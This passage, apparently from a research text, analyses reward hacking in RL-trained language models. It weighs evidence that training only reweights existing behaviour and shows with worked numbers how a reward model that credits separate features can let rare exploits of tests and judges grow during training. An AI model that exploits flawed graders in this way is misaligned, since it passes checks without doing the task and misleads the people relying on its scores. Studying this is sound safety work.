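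If training only reweights existing behaviour, developers could look for likely exploits by sampling the starting model. Some of the evidence on flaws supports this. Among programs that the tests wrongly accepted, Zhang found that nine of 11 groups of recurring mistakes were at least as common in programs from untrained models as in those from trained ones. Under the KL penalty that Yue and Vance used, 94.5% of the right answers that trained policies gave to new questions were the same ones they had given before training.

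But even if training only reweights responses the model can already produce, this offers limited protection. A language model gives almost every possible string some probability, so whether it "already" produces an exploit depends on how many times one samples it. To be 95% confident that a pattern appears in fewer than one in a million responses, a developer would have to sample about three million responses without seeing it. Training didn't exploit two of the eight biases that Wang, Hao and colleagues added to a judge, but a longer run might have.

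The policy also changes during training, so a response that is very unlikely at the start may become likely later. Suppose an exploit needs five unusual features, each of which appears independently in 5% of responses. All five will appear together in about three of every ten million responses. If a judge accepts only the complete combination, a run with 76,800 responses has about a 2% chance of sampling it at all. If a reward model instead adds a little to the score for each feature, the same run will sample each one about 3,840 times at its starting frequency. Training can then make each feature more common separately until the full combination is no longer rare.
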